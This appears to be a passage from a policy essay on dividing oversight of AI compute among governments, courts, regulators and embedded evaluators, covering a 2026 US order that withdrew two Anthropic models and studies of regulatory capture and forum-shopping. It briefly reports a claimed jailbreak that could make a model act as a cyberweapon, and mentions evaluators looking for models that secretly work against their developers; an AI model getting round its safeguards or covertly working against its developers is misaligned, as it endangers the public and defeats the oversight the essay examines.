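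| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Licence applications, sellers' reports and its own tests of models | Sales of advanced chips to foreign buyers and, in June 2026, access to two models | The president, Congress and, within limits, the courts |
| The Netherlands and Japan | Sales of chipmaking equipment | Exports of that equipment | Their own legislatures and courts; Washington can add restrictions |
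| Taiwan and South Korea | Chip and memory production | Exports of chips and memory | The same, with more direct American control |
| China | Chip purchases by Chinese companies and exports of materials | Those purchases and exports | No outside body |
| European Commission | Developers' notices, documents and incident reports, and the models themselves | The supply of a model in Europe | European courts and lawmakers |
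| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | Data centres that need state permits, but no training runs | Congress and the courts |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Orders, customers and the amount of use | Supply to a customer | The governments that regulate them |
| Evaluators | Models that developers share | Nothing | Developers, who can limit access |
| Researchers who track data centres | Buildings, power supply and published accounts | Nothing | Nobody |

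### Are these bodies formally independent?

Most of the bodies that hold a check on AI compute are independent of one another. The Commerce Department did not create the Dutch government, the European Commission or the state of California, and it can't dismiss their officials. Vincent Ostrom also expected such bodies to hold vetoes over one another, but few of these do.

Nearly all the vetoes in the table apply to companies. The Netherlands can block ASML's exports, and the Commission can take a model off the European market, but neither can make Commerce grant a licence or withdraw an order. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, which does limit American policy, but this is a threat between rivals with no agreed rules for its use.

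Bodies that look separate inside the American government may not be. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, belongs to an agency within the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office, does not always write its own rules. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. All of these bodies answer to the president.

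### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on AI models for the first time, with a tool it had used mostly on chips. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with the more capable Mythos 5.

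On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic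 and supplies it with computing power. A senior official also told reporters that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust in it, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without being jailbroken.

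Many observers suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. In February and March the government had named the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, and the jailbreak may have been as serious as Sacks wrote, but Commerce published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

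Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff who worked with that model. On 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American institutions (Maldonado 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). The government published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied it.

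On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It held back the general release until the administration approved it in July. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) examined it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*, and it was unclear whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, evaluators such as Britain's institute could lose early access to American models. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

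### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority cited in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered people such as a Canadian nurse or a French engineer working in San Francisco.

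A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members doubted Commerce already had the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it.

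The government has a reasonable reply, but it supports limits on certain answers or on bulk use better than it supports a ban on every foreign user. Export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, and Rozenshtein thought it might therefore cover some answers from a model, such as working code for a cyberattack. Foreign rivals can also train their own models on a large number of another model's answers.

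### Who could have stopped or reviewed it?

Other federal departments had no formal say. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. When asked whether his office had analysed the risk itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes that CAISI can test models but can't restrict them, and proposes letting Commerce act only on a written finding from CAISI. That would force officials to put their evidence in writing, but it would be a weak check on the Commerce Secretary because CAISI answers to the secretary.

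The courts could have reviewed the order, but only on narrow grounds. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the general law that requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Negotiation led Commerce to lift the controls a week later, which restored access to the models before a court could order it.

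A court reviewed the government's evidence more fully in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The government had to give the court the official record behind its decision to call the company a supply-chain risk. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim". Nobody obtained a comparable ruling on the evidence for the June order while it was in force.

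Congress could have changed the law, but it rarely does so within three weeks. Four of its members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, who had tested the model, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the statute requires for emerging technologies. They requested answers by 26 June, but a letter from individual members cannot suspend an order.

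Foreign governments had even less influence. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The European Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, and they would not have helped because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but not to keep one available. Amazon could apparently alert the government to a danger, but neither it nor any other cloud company could lawfully keep the models running for foreign users.

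There is a case for letting one office act alone at first, because if a model really had become an effective cyberweapon, waiting for four departments to agree could have done great harm. That justifies a fast order, but not the lack of a prompt review afterwards. Maldonado suggests written notice, a chance to reply, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. A requirement that the order lapse unless an independent body renewed it would serve the same purpose.

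### How polycentric is the arrangement?

Monitoring is the most polycentric part of oversight. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, cloud companies, evaluators and satellite analysts collect different information, and one can sometimes notice what another has missed. But much of that information comes from developers, so these observers are less independent of one another than they may appear.

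The power to block AI compute is more concentrated. China has its own supply of chips, though a weaker one, and sets its own rules. It shares almost none of those rules with the United States, so the two together resemble fragmentation more than a polycentric system in the Ostroms' sense. The countries and companies that rely on American chip technology adjust mainly to the US Commerce Department rather than to one another.

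Other authorities can partly make up for a US Commerce Department that is too lenient. The Netherlands can refuse to export a machine, and the European Commission can withdraw a dangerous model from its market, even if the US government disagrees. But no one else can do all of Commerce's work. By July 2026, its export-control office had not added anyone to its trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest such gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global reported.

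If Commerce is too harsh, or favours one company over another, the others can do much less. They can protest, sue or wait for Congress, but none of them can issue a licence that Commerce has refused. This is a serious weakness if the worry is regulatory capture, because a captured regulator may do as much harm by refusing licences to a favoured company's rivals as by granting them to the company itself.

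## Does dividing oversight make capture harder?

An overseer of AI compute might be captured by the firms it oversees or by the officials and politicians who run the system. A chip designer could offer a licensing official a well-paid job, or supply so much of an agency's technical advice that its officials come to think as the firm does. Officials and politicians could use a licensing power to punish a critic or reward a donor, even if every firm in the industry objected.

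The two kinds of capture can occur together, for instance when a minister and a favoured developer both gain from denying chips to the developer's rival. But they need different remedies. A rule that keeps inspectors from taking industry jobs protects an agency from firms, but not from a president who can dismiss its head. Letting private bodies do some of the inspections makes the system less dependent on the president, but possibly more dependent on the firms.

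### The argument for division

If a single office grants every licence, it also collects all the information about each applicant. Its favour is very valuable to companies, and nobody else knows enough to notice when it abuses its position. If several bodies divide the information and the powers, each can do less for a company, which still has to deal with the rest after winning one over. If their work also overlaps, an honest body can discover and publish what a captured one has ignored. A company that expects this has less reason to try to influence any of them.

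In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort built an economic model of part of this argument. They assumed that regulators do not care about the public interest and would make private deals with the firm they regulate. The firm profits from what the government does not know, so it will pay a regulator to keep quiet. The government can prevent this by paying the regulator more for honesty than the firm would pay for silence, but this becomes more expensive as the potential bribe grows. Laffont and Martimort found that splitting tasks and means of monitoring between regulators can reduce their scope for harmful deals. In their model, competition between the regulators makes bribery easier to prevent and leaves society better off.

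Suppose, for example, that a company has broken two rules by owning more chips than it declared and using them for a forbidden training run. It must pay $8 million if one violation is exposed and $10 million if both are. A single inspector who has found both could demand up to $10 million to stay silent, so the government has to offer about that much for an honest report.

Now suppose one inspector counts the chips and another examines the training run, and neither knows what the other has found. If one reports a violation, the other's silence saves the company only $2 million, the difference between the two penalties. An inspector who wants to be sure the company will pay a bribe can therefore ask for no more than $2 million. Rewards of about $2 million each keep both inspectors honest, at less than half the cost.

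This saving disappears if the penalties add up. If each violation cost the company $5 million regardless of the other, each inspector could sell silence for $5 million, and the rewards would come to $10 million again. Division helps in the example because the value of one inspector's silence depends on what the other does.

The result also depends on how cautious the regulators are. Laffont and Martimort assumed that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, a bolder inspector could ask for $7 million. If the other inspector had found nothing, the company would gain by paying. If the company refused, the inspector could still file the report and collect the $2 million reward, so a reward of that size would not deter an inspector willing to try this.

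Regulators are seldom captured for an agreed price. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may never discuss it with anyone, and an agency that relies on a company's engineers may not realise that its own views have changed. The model therefore supports the claim that dividing oversight can make capture harder, but it is little help in estimating how much harder.

Dividing oversight can also waste resources. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two that act in sequence. With two regulators, the firm makes less profit from its private knowledge, but resources are used less efficiently. In compute oversight, a similar loss might occur if a developer gave up a harmless project because two offices each demanded a different concession.

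### Who divides the regulators?

Models of this kind assume that someone above the regulators divides their duties and sets their rewards in the public interest. They are a reasonable guide to capture by firms but little help with capture by officials, because the person at the top may not act in that interest. A president who wants to misuse chip licences can merge two offices, replace the head of one or tell both what to decide. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its export-control and model-testing offices answered to the same secretary, so keeping them separate offered little protection.

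Dividing oversight among bodies that no single person can dismiss, such as courts, state governments and foreign regulators, is more useful against this danger. It also helps that foreign regulators face pressure from different interests. The European Commission's reasons for being lenient or harsh are unlikely to be the same as the White House's. Each may go easy on domestic firms while looking hard for faults in foreign ones.

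However, rivals' accusations are not always reliable. A government that wants to hurt a foreign company has good reason to expose favours the company has received, and nearly as much reason to invent them. Outsiders need access to the evidence to tell whether an accusation is true.

Civil-society groups can expose favours too. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes a regulator that may side with the industry, and a public hearing that gives advocacy groups a chance to change the rule it proposes. How well this works depends partly on how effective the groups are. Much of compute oversight gives them no such chance, because private letters to companies and unpublished testing frameworks involve no hearing. Where hearings do take place, somebody has to pay for the groups to attend.

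### One target or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare a single international AI organisation with a patchwork of smaller ones, and give lobbying arguments for both. A single body may be cheaper to lobby because it is "a single locus of influence". They cite corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is fully immune. Capture of a central body would also do more damage, since its decisions cover everything.

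But only large companies and governments can afford to send representatives to every forum. Cihon and colleagues add that simultaneous meetings around the world already put a heavy burden on civil society, and that each additional organisation has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce.

Suppose that eight bodies make rules about AI compute, and that following each one takes a full-time expert at $200,000 a year. A large developer can easily spend $1.6 million a year to follow them all. A consumer group with $400,000 a year can follow only two, so it can't oppose the developer at the other six. If one body made all the rules, the developer could send eight experts there and the consumer group could send two, and officials would hear from both sides on every question.

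Division therefore makes lobbying more expensive for everyone, but it hurts poorer groups most. Whether it protects the public depends on what a lobbyist gains by winning over only some of the bodies. If each body sets the rules for a different part of the industry, a lobbyist benefits from each one they win over. If several bodies examine the same cluster, and any of them can publish evidence that the others must answer, a lobbyist who wins over seven of eight may still gain nothing.

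There is little evidence on which effect is usually larger. Cihon and colleagues offer historical examples rather than a systematic comparison. The studies of polycentric governance that Baldwin and colleagues reviewed include a few cases of private gain, and even fewer in which dividing authority may have prevented it.

Cihon and colleagues also note that a decentralised system would fail as badly as a central one only if all its institutions broke down, or failed to adapt, at the same time. This sounds unlikely if the institutions are independent, but much more likely if they all rely on the same companies.

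### Correlated capture

Capture is correlated when the same influence affects several overseers at once. This can happen without anyone bribing them all, if they depend on the same firms, or the same government, for something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

Expertise is one example. Few people know how to inspect a very large training run, and many of them have worked for the companies that carry out such runs. A Californian agency, a European regulator and a nonprofit might all hire from the same three developers. Their new staff could be honest and still share a belief, learned at those companies, that a certain kind of monitoring is good enough.

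Funding can have the same effect, as when several research groups rely on grants from one investor in AI companies. The investor may never give any of them an instruction, but they all know which findings could make the next grant harder to get.

Access may be the most serious problem for AI compute because so few countries have much of it. Gomes (2026) gathers figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which customers rent computing. Only 30 of those countries have regions with graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips. China and the United States have 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Measured by the performance of GPU clusters, the United States has about three-quarters of the total and China about 15 per cent.

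Gomes uses these figures to argue for wider access to AI models in poorer countries. The same figures also suggest that regulators in most of the world would have to get their information about the largest clusters from the same few companies, or from one of two governments. A regulator that offends a cloud company may wait longer for answers and has no one else to ask.

Correlated capture can make divided oversight worse than a single office. When three agencies approve a project, the public may believe that each has separately confirmed it is safe. If all three relied on the developer's own measurements, their approvals rest on a single source, the party with the most to gain. A single regulator would at least not lead the public to think that other agencies had checked its work.

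### Who pays the monitor?

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually strong evidence about one source of correlated capture. Large polluting plants there had to get environmental audits from private firms, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants by lottery for the new arrangement and kept the rest under the old one. Plants in the new arrangement no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned to plants at random and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned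 more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by polluting less, which suggests that they had been relying on false reports to avoid the cost of cleaning up.

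Gujarat already had many separate auditors before the trial, but competition among them did not help, because they competed to please the plants. Dividing the work among still more auditors on the same terms would probably have made no difference. Capture depended on who selected and paid the auditors, and on whether anyone checked their results.

The trial is a limited guide to AI compute. The researchers changed several things together, so the results do not show whether the central fund alone would have worked. A technician can return to a chimney and measure it again, but nobody can repeat an inspection of a training run unless the company reopens its systems. The new arrangement also needed someone honest to run the fund and the lottery, so it could protect auditors from polluters but not from a state government that wanted to shield a favoured plant.

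### The terms evaluators accepted in late 2026

Evaluators who work inside AI companies can learn much that satellite images cannot show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, placed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

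Anthropic announced a continuing arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

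The right to redact mattered a great deal in the assessment that METR began in August, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, this evidence could help other developers progress faster.

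That reason is believable, and METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. But no other evaluator can check METR's reasoning from the published report. This removes much of the benefit of having several overseers, since they can expose one another's mistakes only if they can see the same evidence.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, involved less secrecy. METR found that, with exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The comparison is loose because the two projects covered different subjects, but it suggests a drawback of deeper access: the more sensitive the information evaluators see, the less of it they can publish, and the more the public must rely on their judgement.

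OpenAI began a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give detailed terms for two of the projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions that Apollo Research accepted. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

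| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months |
| **Redaction** | Within agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them; any non-public information in the November report | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
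| **Other limits on publication** | No veto over findings | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |
| **What the evaluator can reveal about the limits** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions |

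Anthropic's terms give the evaluator wider access, while Apollo Research has the most explicit protection against having bad news redacted. The ban on publishing results about internal models is serious because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This lets someone outside management object to a redaction, though the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

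Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, resembles contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A ban on evaluators owning OpenAI shares would not cover this conflict, because the prospect of being bought could influence an evaluator that owns none.

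### Are these evaluators independent enough?

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious fault of the Gujarat auditors, since neither takes a fee from the company for this work. But evaluators still depend on companies for access, much as the auditors depended on plants for fees. The companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators can examine. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

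In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

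Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its November findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this even though it was awkward for Anthropic, so the social ties evidently do not prevent all criticism.

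His point about revocation is harder to answer. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging report, and an evaluator that feared this might choose milder words or an easier subject. Outsiders would find this caution very hard to detect. METR would lose a lot if Anthropic shut it out, but Anthropic could probably find another evaluator.

Having four evaluators at OpenAI helps only a little, because they mostly study different things. Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR examines one very large training run, Transluce reviews tests that OpenAI performs after training, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. This division of work may be efficient, as with the police departments in Elinor Ostrom's studies, but if one evaluator misses something, the other three may not be looking for it.

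METR's work at both companies has a similar drawback. It lets METR compare their practices, which neither company could do alone, but if METR is wrong about how to detect a dangerous training run, it may overlook the same danger at both.

### When division protects

Division works best against capture by firms if the overseers can gather evidence about the same thing from different sources, as they can for the size of a cluster. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold, an electricity company knows how much power the site draws, and an inspector can count the racks. A developer that wanted to hide a large cluster would have to mislead all three, and a discrepancy between any two would give the third a reason to look more closely. Division works much less well for overseeing what the chips are computing, because nearly all the evidence currently comes from the developer.

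A legal right of access would help, because an inspector who has one can anger a company and still return the next day, while an evaluator under contract may not be able to. The European Commission has such a right for models on the European market, but it could still rely on the company's own experts to interpret what it finds.

The lesson from Gujarat is that someone other than the company should select and pay the evaluators, and that others should repeat part of their work. For AI, a fund supported by all the large developers could pay a second team to repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests. The second team would need the same unredacted evidence, but it could keep that evidence confidential and publish only whether it reached the same result. This would partly address the companies' concern about helping their rivals.

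Government funding is a riskier solution. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including with funding and guarantees of access. This support could make evaluators independent of the companies, but an official who controls their budget could reward them for finding fault with a company the government dislikes. A safer option would be a fund with a budget fixed for several years and trustees whom neither the companies nor the president can remove.

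Watchdogs could follow more regulators if the regulators all published their proposed rules, evidence and decisions in one place. A small consumer group might then monitor eight regulators without sending anyone to eight sets of meetings. The regulators would still make their decisions separately, but this would remove some of the burden that Cihon and colleagues worry about.

Exposure also has to lead to action. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. The same is true of findings about governments. If a government banned a model for political reasons, an evaluator might show that the model was no more dangerous than its competitors, but the company would still need a court or legislature with the power to lift the ban.

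## Do firms and states shop for the weakest overseer?

A company that dislikes its overseer may be able to move to a more lenient one instead of capturing it. Governments can do much the same with international bodies. Dividing oversight protects against capture, but it may also help companies and governments escape oversight by giving them more overseers to choose from.

### Four ways to shop

Cihon and colleagues distinguish four forms of forum-shopping. The examples in the table apply them to AI compute.

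| Form | Example | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a matter to another body | A government that expects to lose an argument about chip exports in a security forum raises it in a trade forum. | A second body with a claim to the subject |
| Leaving a body | A developer ends its agreement with a critical evaluator and keeps a friendlier one. | Little to lose by leaving |
| Creating a new body | States that object to the existing rules on AI found their own organisation. | Money, members and acceptance by others |
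| Playing several bodies against each other | A cloud company tells two countries that it will build wherever inspections are lighter. | Bodies that want the same company |

*Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* (2000) adds forum-blocking, in which a powerful state stops an organisation from taking up a subject. Its example is copyright at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, where an official said that copyright was not a priority.

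Forum-shopping works only under three conditions. The shopper must have a real choice of overseer, which a company lacks if a single office issues the licence it needs. Moving must be less of a burden than meeting the stricter overseer's demands. Other authorities must also recognise the chosen body's decision, or at least not undo it. For example, a permit from a lenient country is little use to a developer whose main customers live in a country that bans the model.

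### How intellectual property reached the WTO

Powerful states meet these conditions more easily than weak ones. In the 1970s, developing countries used the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority, to seek easier access to patented technology. Rich countries resisted and, as Cihon and colleagues recount, tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, another UN body, and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), overruling developing countries' protests.

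The result was the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires WTO members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks to a minimum standard. The WTO suited the United States and its allies because they could link intellectual property to trade. Any country that wanted the benefits of membership had to accept TRIPS. If a member then broke the agreement, another member could win a ruling against it and impose trade sanctions.

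Developing countries later shopped for forums too. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer, 2004) describes how they took their objections to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose aims were closer to their own. There they questioned the existing rules and developed new ones. According to *The Second Transformation of the International Intellectual Property Regime* (2022), rule-making has also moved from the WTO to bilateral and regional trade and investment agreements, which are now setting new minimum standards. Investors can enforce some of these standards directly against governments, whereas only states can bring cases at the WTO.

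The United States led most of the successful moves between forums that Cihon and colleagues describe. It could take an issue to a body that could impose sanctions and get other countries to follow, while weaker states mostly found forums where they could contest the result. The same would probably be true of AI compute, because a country that controls the supply of chips can offer chips to governments that accept its preferred forum.

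Forum-shopping can also help get around an obstructive body. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum in the 1990s and secured a ban through a separate treaty, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But states sometimes choose a new forum because it is too weak to constrain them and will still satisfy their voters.

### What American banks show

The best measurements of overseers' leniency come from American banking. Nationally chartered banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while state-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Examiners from all these bodies rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for those in the most serious trouble. A poor rating brings more examinations, often higher fees, and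 sometimes an order to raise more capital.

Comparing each regulator's average ratings would be misleading, because weak banks may seek out lenient regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying banks that could not choose their next examiner. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size. The timetable does not depend on the bank's health, so neither group should systematically find the bank in worse condition.

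Agarwal and colleagues studied bank examinations from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal examiners were much stricter than state examiners. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits during periods of federal examination, which suggests that federal examiners made them admit and correct problems. Their lending did not grow more slowly during those periods.

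State leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures. An individual bank was 40 per cent more likely to become severely distressed later if the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove leniency caused the distress.

Local unemployment explained state regulators' leniency toward banks better than any other factor the study tested. Another reason was that state agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no support for the claim that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient without corruption, for instance because its region needs the tax revenue from a data centre.

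The rotation study measures the difference between regulators that a bank could exploit by switching charters. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examines banks that did switch between national and state charters. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charters received a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, the shares were about one-third and about one-half.

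This could just mean that regulators accept the healthiest applicants. To test this, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Because actual fees can depend on ratings, he calculated what each bank would have paid if banks differed only in size. Switching still improved ratings considerably. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, the opposite of what one would expect if their new regulators had picked the safest.

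Regulators have a motive to be lenient, since fees from banks fund most of them. Colonial Bank shows how a bank might take advantage of this. It changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The OCC was preparing to downgrade Colonial at the time of the last change, and believed that this was why the bank left. Colonial failed in 2009.

Banks sometimes switch regulators for reasons other than seeking weaker oversight. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found that regulators seem to specialise, so a bank with a new strategy may do better under a regulator suited to that strategy. Switching also lets a bank leave examiners who discourage change to avoid the work it creates.

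### When choice is efficient

Tarko and Farrant (2019), in *The efficiency of regulatory arbitrage*, point out that most industries have several regulators, although economists who distrust regulators often assume there is only one. They set out a defence of letting firms choose, on the grounds that an agency that imposes pointless costs will lose firms to its rivals, much as the towns in Vincent Ostrom's early work might lose residents. In the 1980s, for example, a gas company planning a pipeline in southern California asked for federal rather than state regulation. Its customers supported the request, and the change meant less trouble for the company and lower gas prices.

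Tarko and Farrant nevertheless call this optimism unrealistic. A firm that gets an unfavourable assessment from one agency can contest it before another, and a firm that gets a favourable one can use it as a legal defence. The result therefore tends to be the rule the firm wants, which may be efficient or may merely suit the firm.

The defence is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. The pipeline's customers paid for the gas, so their support was good evidence that federal regulation served them better. But the people a dangerous AI model might harm usually have no say in choosing its overseer.

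Suppose a safety test costs a developer $5 million. If the test prevents only $2 million of expected harm, society is better off if the developer moves somewhere that doesn't require it. If the test instead prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $1 million would fall on the developer and the rest on other people, the developer still gains $4 million by moving, but everyone else loses $49 million. In both cases the strict regulator sees only that a company has left, so it cannot tell from the departure whether its rule was wasteful.

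Competition does not by itself remove the regulatory differences that firms exploit. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) contrasts this with financial trading, where buying in a cheap market and selling in an expensive one brings the two prices together. Boyer and Kempf (2016) argue in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency of Banking Regulation* that the main damage is national authorities' loss of the ability to regulate risk-taking efficiently when banks can invest anywhere in the world, rather than lower standards as such.

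### Data centres and subsidiaries

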